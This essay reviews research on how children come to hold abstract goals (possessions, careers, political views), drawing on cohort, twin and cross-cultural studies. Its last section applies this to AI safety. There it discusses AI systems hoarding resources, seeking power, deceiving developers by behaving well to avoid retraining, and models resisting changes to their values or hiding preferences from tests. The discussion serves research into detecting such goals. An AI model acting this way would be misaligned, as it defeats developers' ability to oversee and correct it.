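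Suzanna Opree and colleagues came closer to testing a childhood proxy by surveying 466 Dutch children aged 8 to 11 twice, a year apart. Children who saw more advertising wanted more of the advertised products, and wanting them predicted an increase in materialism. The gradual account predicts this pattern, in which children first want particular toys and later come to believe that possessions in general are important. In another paper on the same children, Opree and colleagues found that those who were less satisfied with their lives became more materialistic over the year, but only if they saw a lot of advertising, possibly because unhappy children don't look to possessions for happiness unless someone suggests it.

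But the children had not grown up by the end of that year, and people's interest in money keeps changing in adulthood. Kasser and colleagues (2014) followed young Americans from 18 to 30 and found that those who became less materialistic tended to become happier. So even if Ruth's coin tin failed to predict her values at 18, it could in principle predict them at 30, though that seems unlikely.

### Careers

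Researchers know more about careers, because cohort studies routinely ask teenagers what they want to do and later record what they did. Using the 1958 British cohort, Ingrid Schoon (2001) found that sixteen-year-olds who hoped to be scientists, engineers or health professionals were more likely than others to be in such jobs at 33, but their maths scores mattered too. With the 1970 cohort, Julie Ashby and Schoon (2010) found that teenagers who thought it important to get on in their job earned more at 34 than less ambitious teenagers did.

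The constant-motive account would predict Ashby and Schoon's finding that people with a general wish to get ahead at 16 tended to earn more later, whatever job they ended up in. But people's jobs don't always reflect their goals. If Ruth wants to be a vet at 16 and is an accountant at 30, she may have changed her mind, or she may still want to be one but have failed chemistry. Someone else may be a vet because her parents owned the practice. Using adult occupations to measure adult goals therefore makes early ambitions seem less lasting than they are in some people and more lasting in others.

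Interests may be a better guide, because researchers can ask about them in the same way at every age. Douglas Low and colleagues (2005) combined 66 longitudinal studies of vocational interests, such as a liking for practical, artistic or scientific work, in people aged 12 to 40. Even in early adolescence, people largely kept their rank on interests, more so than on personality traits. Stability rose sharply between ages 18 and 22 and then stayed high. Helwig's students, who kept changing the job they named but often stayed with the same kind of work, fit this pattern.

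This is the best evidence from long-term studies that the content of adult goals starts to form early. A twelve-year-old who likes taking radios apart has a fair chance of still liking similar activities at thirty, and may not yet know that electrical engineering exists. But most twelve-year-olds already know a good deal about jobs, including which ones have higher status, so the studies in Low's review begin too late to show whether these interests existed before the child had any concept of a career.

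### What each account can take from this

The constant-motive account does badly in the one area where researchers have tested it over decades. If a wish for safety led fearful children to conservatism, fear at five or seven should have predicted right-wing views in the British cohorts, and it didn't. Poor measurement explains only part of this result. The American mothers' ratings of fear had a reliability of about 0.6, and correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.08 to only about 0.10. Early temperament can be a useful predictor, though. *Childhood temperament and adulthood personality differentially predict life outcomes* reports that ratings from before age six predicted a wide range of outcomes up to 30 years later, often improving on predictions from adult personality alone.

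The failure is evidence against fear as the source of conservatism, but not against constant motives in general. These studies can't detect a motive that everyone has to the same degree. If all children want other people's respect equally, that wish could drive every one of them without predicting which will become a banker, because they would differ only in what they learned to respect.

The political studies barely test the gradual account, because childhood fearfulness or restlessness is not an early form of a political goal such as lower taxes. A childhood proxy for a political goal would be something like getting angry when another child gets an unfair share of the cake, and none of these cohorts seems to have data on that. The studies of careers and possessions support the account better, because researchers asked children what they liked or wanted and found that the answers predicted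 something similar later. However, those children were at least eight, and most were over twelve.

The weak results in politics are roughly what the concept-gated account predicts, since it implies little connection between what a child is like at four and her adult ideology once family background is accounted for. But researchers would also get weak results if they measured the wrong thing at four. The account's more distinctive prediction is that the goal appears soon after the concept. A study that measures temperament at four and politics at 18 misses the years when this should happen. Researchers could test the prediction by visiting the same children every year from about eight to fifteen and measuring what they understand about society, what makes them angry, and what they would give up some of their pocket money to change.

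## Comparisons of twins, cultures and atypical development

Strict mothers in the American cohort tended to have conservative children, but Wegemer and Vandell couldn't tell whether the mothers had passed on their politics through upbringing or genes. Researchers can't assign children different genes to find out, or raise a child without language to see what she would want. They can instead compare people who already differ in useful ways: twins, child street sellers, deaf people who never learned a language, and autistic people.

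### How twins separate genes from upbringing

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins resemble each other more in some attitude than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason.

Jungkunz and Marx (2025), in *Parental income moderates the influence of genetic dispositions on political interest*, explain how this comparison divides the differences between people into three shares. The genetic share is the heritability. The shared environment is anything else that makes twins alike, such as their parents' income. The individual environment is whatever makes them different, such as having different friends, and it also includes errors of measurement. The correlation between identical twins is the genetic share plus the shared environment.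 For fraternal twins, it is half the genetic share plus the shared environment. It follows that:

genetic share = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

shared environment = identical correlation − genetic share

individual environment = 1 − identical correlation

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites correlations from an earlier German study that show how this works. Authoritarianism here means a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. Support for hierarchy means wanting some groups, preferably one's own, to rank above others.

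| | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genetic share | Shared environment | Individual environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Support for hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

These shares are only a first estimate, because they assume that people choose partners without regard to their views, when people tend to marry those with similar views. The parents in that study had a correlation of 0.45 in authoritarianism. Fraternal twins with similar parents inherit similar genes from both sides, so they share more than half of them. Jungkunz and Marx correct for this by replacing 0.5, the usual figure for the genes fraternal twins share, with 0.5 + 0.5 × h² × r, where h² is the genetic share and r is the parents' correlation. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.626 for authoritarianism. The genetic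 share then rises from 0.56 to 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.626), or about 0.75, and the shared environment falls to 0.13.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that genes account for, so a heritability of 75% wouldn't mean that genes produced three-quarters of Ruth's views. It can also change with people's circumstances. Jungkunz and Marx found that genes accounted for about 38% of the differences in German adolescents' interest in politics, but only about 23% when the parents' income was one standard deviation below average. They suggest that poverty may keep children from developing an interest they would otherwise have had.

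The method's main assumption is that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the attitude. Suppose Ruth had an identical twin who shared her friends and read the same newspaper, while the fraternal twins next door had different friends and read different newspapers. Ruth and her sister might have similar politics because of their friends, but the formula would attribute the extra similarity to their genes. *Twin Studies of Political Behavior: Untenable Assumptions?*, a critique of an influential American twin study, treats this assumption as the most serious weakness. Jungkunz and Marx reply that, according to current research, such differences in treatment either don't exist or are unrelated to political attitudes.

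### Political attitudes at home and after leaving it

Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, followed twins through childhood and adolescence and combined the results with data on adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between ages 9 and 17. In the early twenties, genes accounted for a sizeable share of the differences in political attitudes among people who had left their parents' home, and this share remained stable through adulthood.

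The result for nine-year-olds is hard to interpret. A child who has no idea what a tax is may answer a question about taxes almost at random, and random answers count as individual environment. The genetic share would then be close to zero whatever the child was like. Random answering can't explain the result at 17, because by that age twins' shared upbringing had made them similar. But the 17-year-olds and the adults were different people, so some of the difference between them could be generational. Young people who have left home may also differ from those who stay.

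Other studies found a similar pattern. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* (Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues, 2018) reports that a study of twins aged 9 to 75 found that the shared environment had a large influence on conservatism before the age of 20, and that genes mattered most in adulthood. Three of the study's researchers later worked with Hatemi, so it isn't fully independent of Hatemi's study. An adoption study of 12- to 15-year-olds also found that the shared environment had a strong influence and genes a weaker one. This is useful support because adoption studies don't need to assume that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar environments.

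The evidence from Germany is less consistent. In 2020, Hufer, Kornadt and colleagues compared twins aged about 17 with twins aged about 23, using data from TwinLife, a large study that began in 2014. The twins rated how close they felt to eight political parties, which the researchers had arranged from left to right. Genetic effects were substantial and increased with age, as in Hatemi's study. But the shared environment had little influence, whereas Hatemi found that it had a large influence at 17.

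Kandler and colleagues preregistered a prediction that they would find the same increase in 1,440 TwinLife families, whose twins were 15, 21 or 27 on average. The genetic variance did not change significantly with age for either authoritarianism or support for hierarchy, but the researchers acknowledge that a larger study might find differences they missed. There were 553 complete pairs of twins in the youngest group and only 281 in the oldest, and the four-question attitude scales were not very reliable. The researchers also surveyed each family only once on these attitudes, so they couldn't separate the effects of age from those of birth year.

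Kandler and colleagues did find one change with age, in an influence that twins shared with each other but not with their other brothers and sisters. It had little effect on authoritarianism at 15 and a significant effect in the two older groups. They suggest that twins may talk about politics more as they become adults, or have the same friends. Contact between adult twins could also be a problem for Hatemi's result. If identical twins stay in closer touch than fraternal twins after they leave home, they may continue to influence each other more. The twin method would count the resulting similarity as genetic, and it would appear in the early twenties, when Hatemi found a genetic share.

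Because Kandler and colleagues also surveyed parents, they could partly answer the question about strict mothers. They found that parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through both genes and upbringing. These influences tend to occur together, because a child who inherits a leaning towards obedience from strict parents is also raised by them. This overlap accounted for about 17% of the differences in authoritarianism after correction for measurement error. For support for hierarchy, they found no significant effect of parental upbringing, and individual experience mattered more. Parents may therefore pass on the value of obedience more successfully than a view about which groups should rank above others.

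### A new goal or an old leaning

Suppose Ruth has hated being told what to do since she was four. Her parents are committed socialists, and at 17 she agrees with them because she has heard few other views. By 21 she has left home, chosen her own friends and newspapers, and become a libertarian. If many people follow their own leanings once they leave home, genetic differences will begin to affect political views in the early twenties, even though the leanings are much older. This would fit the constant-motive account. It would also fit the gradual account if Ruth's politics had developed out of her early quarrels about bedtime.

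A late genetic share could also come from a new goal. Ruth may have had no strong feelings about authority until she first paid tax, and genes may affect how people react to that experience. Genes could also influence her politics through her circumstances. If she inherited a talent for maths, she might get a well-paid job and come to dislike taxes because she pays a lot. Her genes would then have contributed to her political goal without giving her any early motive for it.

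The timing counts against a simple version of the concept-gated account. The adolescents Adelson studied could reason from political principles by 15 or 16. If genetic differences began to matter as soon as people had the concepts, Hatemi should have found some genetic influence at 17. Leaving home fits the timing better, which favours the idea that parents had been suppressing something in their children. But this could have been a general readiness to disagree with their parents rather than a political leaning.

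Researchers have had trouble finding the old disposition. Personality is the obvious candidate, but it correlates only weakly with political attitudes. According to *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, even the largest correlations for the five standard personality traits are typically 0.2 to 0.3, which accounts for 4% to 9% of the variance. Childhood temperament predicts adult ideology even less well. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* reports that genes influenced people's ideology at the first survey, but there was no evidence that they influenced how it changed afterwards. This is another difficulty, because if people spent years moving towards the politics that suited them, genes should have helped to explain the changes. The study could have missed a quick shift on leaving home if it happened before the first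 survey.

Interest in politics may start earlier than political opinions. Jungkunz and Marx found that genes accounted for about 38% of the differences in interest in both of their groups, whose average ages were 11 and 17. They suggest that genes may affect curiosity about complicated things or willingness to engage with other people. Kornadt and colleagues similarly suggest an inherited motive to join organised groups and have influence in a community. If so, Ruth could have been drawn to politics at 11 because she liked organising people, and her family could have supplied the opinions. That would fit the constant-motive account, but neither team measured the motive it proposed.

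The measure of political interest was also a single question with four possible answers. An 11-year-old might say she is very interested in politics because she enjoys the news, or because she is keen on most school subjects. Van Ditmars and Ksiazkiewicz (2024), in *The gender gap in political interest*, found that the heritability of interest was fairly large and stable for boys and young men aged 11 to 25, but not for girls and young women. The shared environment mattered more for younger girls than for women, and not at all for boys. If genes gave children a lasting motive for politics, upbringing apparently affected whether girls expressed it. This study also used TwinLife data, so it doesn't independently confirm the early genetic share.

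A better test for an old disposition would be whether one twin's behaviour at five predicts the other twin's politics at 25. If anger like Ruth's about unfair slices of cake predicted an identical twin's politics better than a fraternal twin's, some of the same genes would probably be influencing both the anger and the politics. The youngest TwinLife children were about five when the study began and will be about 25 in 2034, but its core data collection ended in 2024, so someone would need to survey them again.

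### Children who work as traders

Children in different countries get very different amounts of experience with money. Jahoda's young Zimbabwean traders were ahead of European children in understanding shop profit. Faster development of general reasoning could explain this only if they were also ahead in other subjects. Kincsesné Vajda notes that in some Asian and African countries, quite young children run shops on their own for a while. She also reports that Lea compared cultures and concluded that children understand economic matters at about the same age, so trading may speed up a fairly common sequence.

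Children in a poor country don't necessarily get this experience. In *South African children's understanding of money and banking*, Bonn and Webley (2000) interviewed 225 Black children aged 7, 9, 11 and 14 in Setswana, their mother tongue. Some lived in a township in Pretoria, and others in rural or semi-urban areas. Some of their ideas were similar to those of children elsewhere, while others reflected their own surroundings. The rural children, who were the poorest, understood money and banking least.

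If wanting wealth depended mainly on understanding money, the Zimbabwean traders should have wanted it earlier than European children, and the rural South African children later than those in the township. Jahoda compared children's understanding, as did Bonn and Webley, so neither study can test these predictions. In Chaplin's American research, poor children became more materialistic than better-off children at 11 to 13, which gives some reason to doubt the second prediction. If the same is true in South Africa, the rural children may have wanted wealth more than the township children did, despite understanding money less.

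Sitabkhan (2012), in *¡Chalinas a 20 Pesos!*, came closer to studying what child traders want. She interviewed 29 indigenous Triqui children who sold craft goods in Oaxaca, Mexico, and 15 children of similar ages who didn't sell. The sellers were aged 5 to 15, and their earnings were part of their families' income. She asked the children about pretend trades of one item for another. Sellers more often compared the prices of the goods. Some non-sellers instead considered what they wanted or needed, treating the goods as things to own rather than sell.

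Selling may therefore change how a child values things. A girl who has no use for a scarf might come to want one because she could get 20 pesos for it. Learning from reward would predict this, since scarves have led to money before. But she may instead have compared prices because she thought the question was about getting a good deal. In real life, she might still choose a doll over a more expensive scarf. The sample was also small, and if children work because their families are poor, poverty alone may make them think more about money.

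Sitabkhan observed an 11-year-old girl in Mumbai selling hairclips at five rupees each. A customer bought seven and paid with a 50-rupee note, so the girl owed her 15 rupees. She handed back ten, said she didn't have enough change, and persuaded the customer to take an eighth clip. The girl evidently knew how to make an extra sale. She may have wanted more money, but Sitabkhan points out that a child seller may also see success as pleasing an adult or selling the way an older child does.

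Understanding how to make a profit takes more than arithmetic. The psychologist Geoffrey Saxe studied children in Brazil who bought boxes of sweets wholesale and sold them. They worked out how much a box would bring in at a given price, such as three bars for 1,000 cruzeiros, and began selling if the total was double the cost of the box. Otherwise they tried another price, such as two bars for 1,000. According to Sitabkhan, some children who didn't sell failed to see that the price had to cover both the cost of the box and the work of selling. Others didn't see that a high price might put customers off. The sellers had learned these things because they needed the money, so their desire for money probably came before a good understanding of profit. That supports the idea that wanting can lead to learning, as it may have done for Ruth and the fashionable trainers. It doesn't show whether understanding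 profit then made the sellers want wealth.

### Earning money without exact numbers

Some deaf people in Nicaragua, whom researchers call homesigners, have never acquired a spoken or signed language. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* describes how they grow up in hearing families who don't sign, without access to special schools or the country's Deaf community. They communicate with gestures they have invented, called homesign, and continue to use them as adults.

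In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on four adult homesigners who had jobs and earned money. When they communicated about more than three things, they didn't reliably hold up the right number of fingers. They also made mistakes when matching the number of objects in one set to the number in another. Homesigners have no such trouble with up to three objects, according to research cited in *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*. *The counting principle makes number words unique* notes that homesigners never learned to recite a list of number words, even though they live among people who count and they use numbers themselves when dealing with money.

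So a person can work for money and spend it without being able to think of exactly ten. A homesigner could recognise a banknote by its colour, know roughly what it buys, and see that a thick pile of notes is more than a thin one. Ruth might also want a lot of money before she could count it. A version of the concept-gated account in which wanting money requires concepts of exact large numbers is therefore probably wrong.

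The result leaves open whether a person can want *wealth* without exact numbers. Spaepen's homesigners may have worked only to pay for food and clothes, much as Wolfe's chimpanzees worked for grapes. Even if the homesigners did not want to be rich, their lack of number concepts might not be the reason. They have also missed years of conversation about who is rich and why, and some of them may have had little chance of becoming rich. These explanations would be hard to separate with only four people.

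Homesigners may also not understand that someone can believe something untrue, a concept children usually have by about five. The study of false beliefs found that watching others interact hadn't been enough for them to learn it. Yet they readily engage with friends and strangers, and show none of the social difficulties common in autism. They appear to want company as much as other people do. In their case, then, a social motive exists without the concept of false belief.

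### Giving when someone is watching

Autistic people may have the concept of reputation but less desire for a good one than other people have. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011) gave a small group of autistic adults and a comparison group real opportunities to donate to charity. The comparison group donated more when someone was watching, while the autistic adults gave about the same amount whether or not anyone was there. Both groups did better on an attention task when someone was present, which suggests that the autistic adults had noticed the observer.

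There are at least two explanations. The autistic adults may not have realised that giving more would improve the observer's opinion of them, or they may have known this and not cared. *Audience effects*, a review published in 2016, discusses both. Many autistic people find it hard to reason about what others are thinking, which would make it difficult to manage their reputation. Other researchers argue that autistic people can manage their reputation but are less interested in social rewards. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* favours the second explanation for the findings by Izuma's team. An average may also hide individual differences, because about 30% of autistic people have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people more sensitive to an audience.

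An experimenter could separate the explanations by telling participants what the observer will think, for example by having her say beforehand that she admires people who give at least half. If the autistic participants then gave more, they had probably cared about their reputation but not realised how their donation would affect it. If they could repeat what she admired and still gave the same amount, a weaker concern for reputation would be more likely. They might also think that trying to impress her would be dishonest, so the experimenter would have to ask why they gave what they did.

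People who are less interested in their reputation aren't necessarily less generous. Studies of how much autistic adults give have produced mixed results. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced social preferences in autism*, asked 16 autistic adults to make real donations to 50 charities. The autistic adults gave less than a comparison group, especially to charities that help people. But Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, found that autistic adults gave more than others to people they didn't feel close to. An earlier study had found the same, with the two groups giving similar amounts to friends. The groups had similar attitudes to money, so the autistic adults' greater generosity to strangers wasn't due to money mattering less to them. The results may differ because giving to a charity and sharing with a stranger are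 different tasks.

Forbes and colleagues suggest that some autistic people may think differently about fairness. If so, they might share equally with a stranger because they believe it is fair, whether or not anyone will admire them. This would be a problem for a constant-motive account in which people pursue justice because they want others' respect, since it would suggest that someone can care about an abstract principle with little help from that motive. But Forbes and colleagues didn't show that fairness was the reason, and the participants were adults, so the finding doesn't show how they came to care about fairness.

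Researchers could make a direct comparison by giving Izuma's donation task to homesigners. If the homesigners gave more when someone was watching, despite not understanding false beliefs, people could care about their reputation without a full concept of what others think. Three-year-olds might then care about it too. If the homesigners gave the same amount either way, despite being sociable, the missing concept would be a more likely reason than a missing motive. Spaepen's team studied only four homesigners, and a clear result from so few people would still need support from larger studies of young children.

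## What AI researchers have drawn from the human case

Power over people is also an abstract goal, since a stolen password, a large bank balance and a loyal army don't look or feel alike. Some researchers worry that AI systems could acquire such a goal. Developers would want to detect it while the systems were still too weak to do much harm. Their chances of doing so may depend on whether abstract goals develop gradually or appear only after the relevant concepts have formed.

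### Whether a dangerous goal would give warning

If the gradual account holds for AI, weaker systems should show crude early forms of a dangerous goal. A system that will one day seek power might first hoard computing time it doesn't need, or ask for access to more files than its task requires. Its developers could treat this behavior as an early proxy, like the ones children form, and change the training before the goal became abstract.

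If the concept-gated account holds, there might be no period when an AI system seeks power but cannot yet hide it. A system that understands what power is will probably also understand that its developers would retrain it if they caught it seeking power. The three-year-olds whom Ding taught about false beliefs already wanted stickers before they were taught, and any adult could see it. A child who started to want something only after she understood false beliefs could hide it from the start.

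On the constant-motive account, an AI system would have the motive early but direct it at something harmless. Developers who saw a weak system pursue high scores in a game might not guess that a stronger one would pursue influence for the same reason.

Even when a goal develops gradually, its early signs may be a poor warning. Most children who hoard coins presumably don't grow up obsessed with wealth. Suppose early hoarding in AI systems had a correlation of 0.27 with later power-seeking, the same as between self-reliance and liberal views in the Blocks' study, and both traits followed a bell curve. A system in the top half for hoarding would then have about a 59% chance of ending up in the top half for power-seeking. Developers who acted on every such sign would raise many false alarms.

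### From winning games to large achievements

AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) proposes how narrow values could turn into broad ones. An agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as examples of something simpler and broader, and then cares about that instead. Ngo compares this with physicists' discovery that Newtonian mechanics is a special case of relativity. One of his human examples is a childhood desire to win games that becomes a desire for large-scale achievements.

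Suppose Ruth, at eight, loves winning races, spelling tests and games of snap. At fifteen she realizes that these wins are all achievements, and she starts wanting to achieve something important. She couldn't have wanted this without the concept of achievement, as the concept-gated account holds. But the new goal gets its motivational strength and some of its content from her earlier goals, as the gradual account holds.

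Ngo thinks that agents trade off simplicity against "conservatism", by which he means keeping the values they already have. Utilitarians, who care mainly about increasing welfare, have gone a long way towards simplicity. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying when it is useful. This is the reverse of functional autonomy, in which a means becomes an end.

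The same could happen in an AI system. Ngo expects early training to produce a mixture of values. People generally approve of some, such as obedience, and approve of others, such as curiosity, only in some contexts. They disapprove of a desire to appear trustworthy without being trustworthy, but may reward it by mistake. Ngo thinks this mixture will produce broadly acceptable behaviour at first. The system might then systematise curiosity and a liking for new tools into a desire for power over the world, or it might systematise obedience and human morality into a desire to do what people would want if they had thought it through. An observer of the early values would find it hard to predict which would happen.

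The observer might not see the change, either. A system that had behaved well because it valued good behaviour could come to behave the same way because this kept its developers happy. Ngo therefore thinks deception could develop fairly continuously. He compares such a system to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning.

Values can also become narrower. Ngo gives the example of someone who wants a successful career in general and comes to care mainly about particular ambitions. An AI system that valued resources might likewise come to value only money, if money was the only resource in its later training. Such narrowing could sometimes make a system safer. If a system behaves well only as part of a plan to get something else, and the plan rarely affects what it does, training may simplify it into a system that just values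 behaving well.

Ngo warns against generalising too quickly from people, who seem to have a strong urge to systematise their moral views but rarely feel the need for a theory of which foods they like. He expects AI systems to systematise less than people do, partly because a brain has less capacity and less data than a large artificial network and so gains more from simplicity.

In a comment on the essay, one critic asked why anyone who values three things for their own sake would give them up for a fourth that sums them up. The critic argued that someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute will still want that after learning what the whole machine does. Ngo replied that people's original values often give no clear answer when they conflict. For example, a person may think it right to divert a runaway trolley by pulling a lever and wrong to push someone in front of it, but also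 think it irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. A broader value can settle the conflict only by overruling one of these judgements.

This reply works better for morality than for ambition. Ruth's wish to win at snap doesn't conflict with her wish to win races, so she has little reason to look for a principle behind them. Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative and gives no data for the childhood example. Psychologists could test it, though. A child who loves winning at five different things should be more likely to become ambitious in general than a child who loves winning only at chess, even if the chess player is just as keen overall. Once ambitious, the first child should also care less about games that achieve nothing.

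### Shards, words and instincts

Ngo starts from values that an agent already has. In 2022 two other AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, tried to explain where a person's first values come from. In their shard theory, a value, or shard, is an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. The result is a shard for friendship. Ruth at eight might have a shard for sweets that is strongest outside the sweet shop, and another for the bicycle that is strongest when the girls she admires ride past.

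Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly build in a fear of death or a love of wealth. Children have to learn these concepts, and each child's brain stores them in different cells, so genes have no fixed place to attach a feeling to. Genes can supply fairly simple rewards, and values grow out of whatever these rewards strengthen. On this account, Ruth's wish for wealth would have to develop gradually from earlier and simpler values.

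Beren Millidge, whose background is in neuroscience and machine learning, borrows from shard theory but gives language a much larger role. People in rich countries can usually satisfy their hunger and thirst easily, so these basic rewards leave many of their choices open. Millidge thinks they make those choices using ideas of what a person should do, which they absorb mainly from the talk around them. A child first learns a concept by hearing people use the word for it. The concept then gains value from praise and blame, and from the other ideas that people mention with it. If adults keep mentioning wealth together with cleverness and hard work, which a child already thinks are good, wealth will begin to seem good to her too.

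On this view, Ruth could want to be rich without ever having owned a coin, and so could her cousin who grew up with phone payments. Millidge's view resembles theories of internalization, and it is closer to the concept-gated account than shard theory is, because the concept comes before its value. Millidge describes it as a speculative hypothesis.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks that innate social drives play a large part in how children acquire such goals. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes asks how an ancient instinct could respond to a learned idea, such as the news that a classmate's sister admires Ruth's bicycle. Byrnes starts with spiders, where an innate circuit in the brainstem reacts to a scuttling shape. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts go with that reaction, so that later the word "spider" alone can trigger it.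 Innate reactions to faces and voices could become attached to thoughts about people in the same way.

Byrnes proposes that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired, which leads them to seek prestige, and perhaps another to feel feared, which leads them to seek dominance. This is a constant-motive account with a suggested mechanism. Byrnes is very confident that the brain combines innate drives with ideas learned from scratch, but considers the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and at best oversimplified.

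If Byrnes is right, Ruth could pursue status all her life without having a concept of it. In an online discussion, Byrnes imagined someone who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams of film stardom at dinner, without ever connecting the two. Another participant replied that people seek prestige in so many forms that they probably have an intuitive concept of it, even if they can't put it into words. An experimenter could offer Ruth a high rank that nobody else would ever learn about. If she only wants people to admire her, the offer shouldn't tempt her.

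### An objection from heritability

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats the mind as close to a blank slate. Genes account for much of the variation in people's values, including about 40% of the variation in political values. Miller also argued that genes' influence on many traits grows as children get older, whereas it should shrink if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

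Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values, not how much, and guessed that genes account for about half of the differences between people. People can inherit different reward systems, which keep acting throughout life. An artificial system that learns from reward starts by acting at random, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its rewards as it trains. Byrnes made a similar point about politics, arguing that a child may have innate drives that would make authoritarian ideas appealing but can't adopt those ideas until she comes across them. This would fit the genetic influence that Hatemi's team found only in adult twins.

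The reply seems right, but if shard theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, twin studies can't provide much support for it either. The reply also leaves open how many innate drives people have, which matters more for AI. If human kindness grows out of a few simple rewards, developers might be able to imitate them. If it depends on dozens of drives that evolved for dealing with relatives, mates and rivals, a system trained on a few rewards might learn to talk about kindness and still end up with very different goals.

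### How language models differ from children

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Its developers then train it to act by rewarding good answers or completed tasks. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Pope argued that human brains also learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of learning from reward, but noted that rewards act on people throughout their lives, including during childhood.

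A model can therefore have a working concept of wealth, rank or deception before anyone has rewarded it for anything, whereas Ruth wanted sweets for years before she knew what wealth was. Ruth's first rewards could only lead her to value things like coins, but a model's first rewards could lead it to value an abstract concept directly. Early warning is less likely without a proxy beforehand. If its developers reward it for finishing tasks, it might come to value finishing tasks, pleasing people or seeming competent, since it already has all three concepts.

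A model may also use some words as Emma used "three", without fully having the concept. It could still acquire the concept later, during the training to act, and developers could watch for this. But learning from text also makes false alarms more likely. People often write about wanting money and power, so a model can write convincingly about wanting to be rich simply because it has learned what such writing is like.

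Children have innate drives for food, comfort and probably other people's approval, but a model inherits no such drives. It therefore lacks one possible source of a wish to dominate, and also any inborn sympathy that might restrain that wish. The constant-motive account applies to a model only if training creates a lasting motive. Developers choose what to reward, but the model may not adopt the goal they had in mind. Pope told AXRP that GPT-4 learned by reducing its prediction errors, but that reducing them is not its goal.

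Puberty gives children new desires at a time that nobody chooses. The nearest equivalent for a model is a new stage of training. Developers know exactly when that stage begins and can compare copies of the model from the day before and the day after, which makes the cause of a new goal easier to find than it is in children. If puberty contributes to the early peak in children's wish for status, that peak is a poor guide to models.

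Parents and teachers watch a child for nearly twenty years, and for much of that time she is weaker than they are and not very good at lying. Developers may have only months to watch a model as it becomes more capable, so they could easily miss that it has learned a proxy for the intended goal. But they can put a thousand copies of the model in the same situation, or repeat the training with one thing changed. These methods work best while the model can't tell it is being tested.

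### Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have more consistent preferences as they become more capable. They gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which of the two they preferred. They then tried to place all the outcomes on one scale, giving each an average value μ (mu) and a spread σ (sigma), which allows for some inconsistency. On this scale:

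chance of choosing A over B = Φ((μA − μB) ÷ √(σA² + σB²))

Φ (phi) converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. Suppose Ruth values a bicycle at 2 and a skateboard at 1, each with a spread of 1. The difference is 1, which we divide by √2 to get about 0.71, so she should choose the bicycle about 76% of the time.

Incoherent preferences don't fit such a scale because they form cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer in more capable models, falling below 1% in the largest, and that the scale fitted those models' choices better.

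This looks like a goal system developing gradually, but better comprehension could also explain it. A weak model may give inconsistent answers because it doesn't understand the outcomes, just as a nine-year-old may answer a question about taxes almost at random. Understanding the outcomes better would make its answers more coherent without changing its goals. The model might also be repeating what it has learned about people's usual preferences. Those preferences are fairly coherent, so a good imitation would be coherent too.

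Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that surveys of models' values can mislead because the answers depend on details of how researchers ask the questions. A model that has to pick one of two outcomes may seem to have a preference even if it would have called them equal if allowed to.

Mazeika and colleagues compared different models, much as a cross-sectional study compares different children, so a smooth trend across models doesn't show that preferences develop smoothly in any one of them. A model also gives up nothing by choosing one sentence over another, so even very consistent choices may not show what it would work to bring about.

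One of their results is more relevant to goals that can form only after the concepts they depend on. More capable models gave answers that were more opposed to changes in their own values. A model can't object to such a change without some idea that its values could change, and it can't reason about how its actions during training will shape later models without some concept of training.

Developers could study this in a single model by saving copies of it throughout its training. They would test whether each copy could apply the idea of retraining to unfamiliar cases, and how much of its score on a task it would give up to avoid being changed. It would support the gradual account if the copies began giving up points before they understood retraining and gave up more as training continued, and the concept-gated account if they gave up nothing until they understood it and a great deal soon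 afterwards. A copy that had worked out the purpose of the test might hide its preference, so the developers would need to start with earlier copies.
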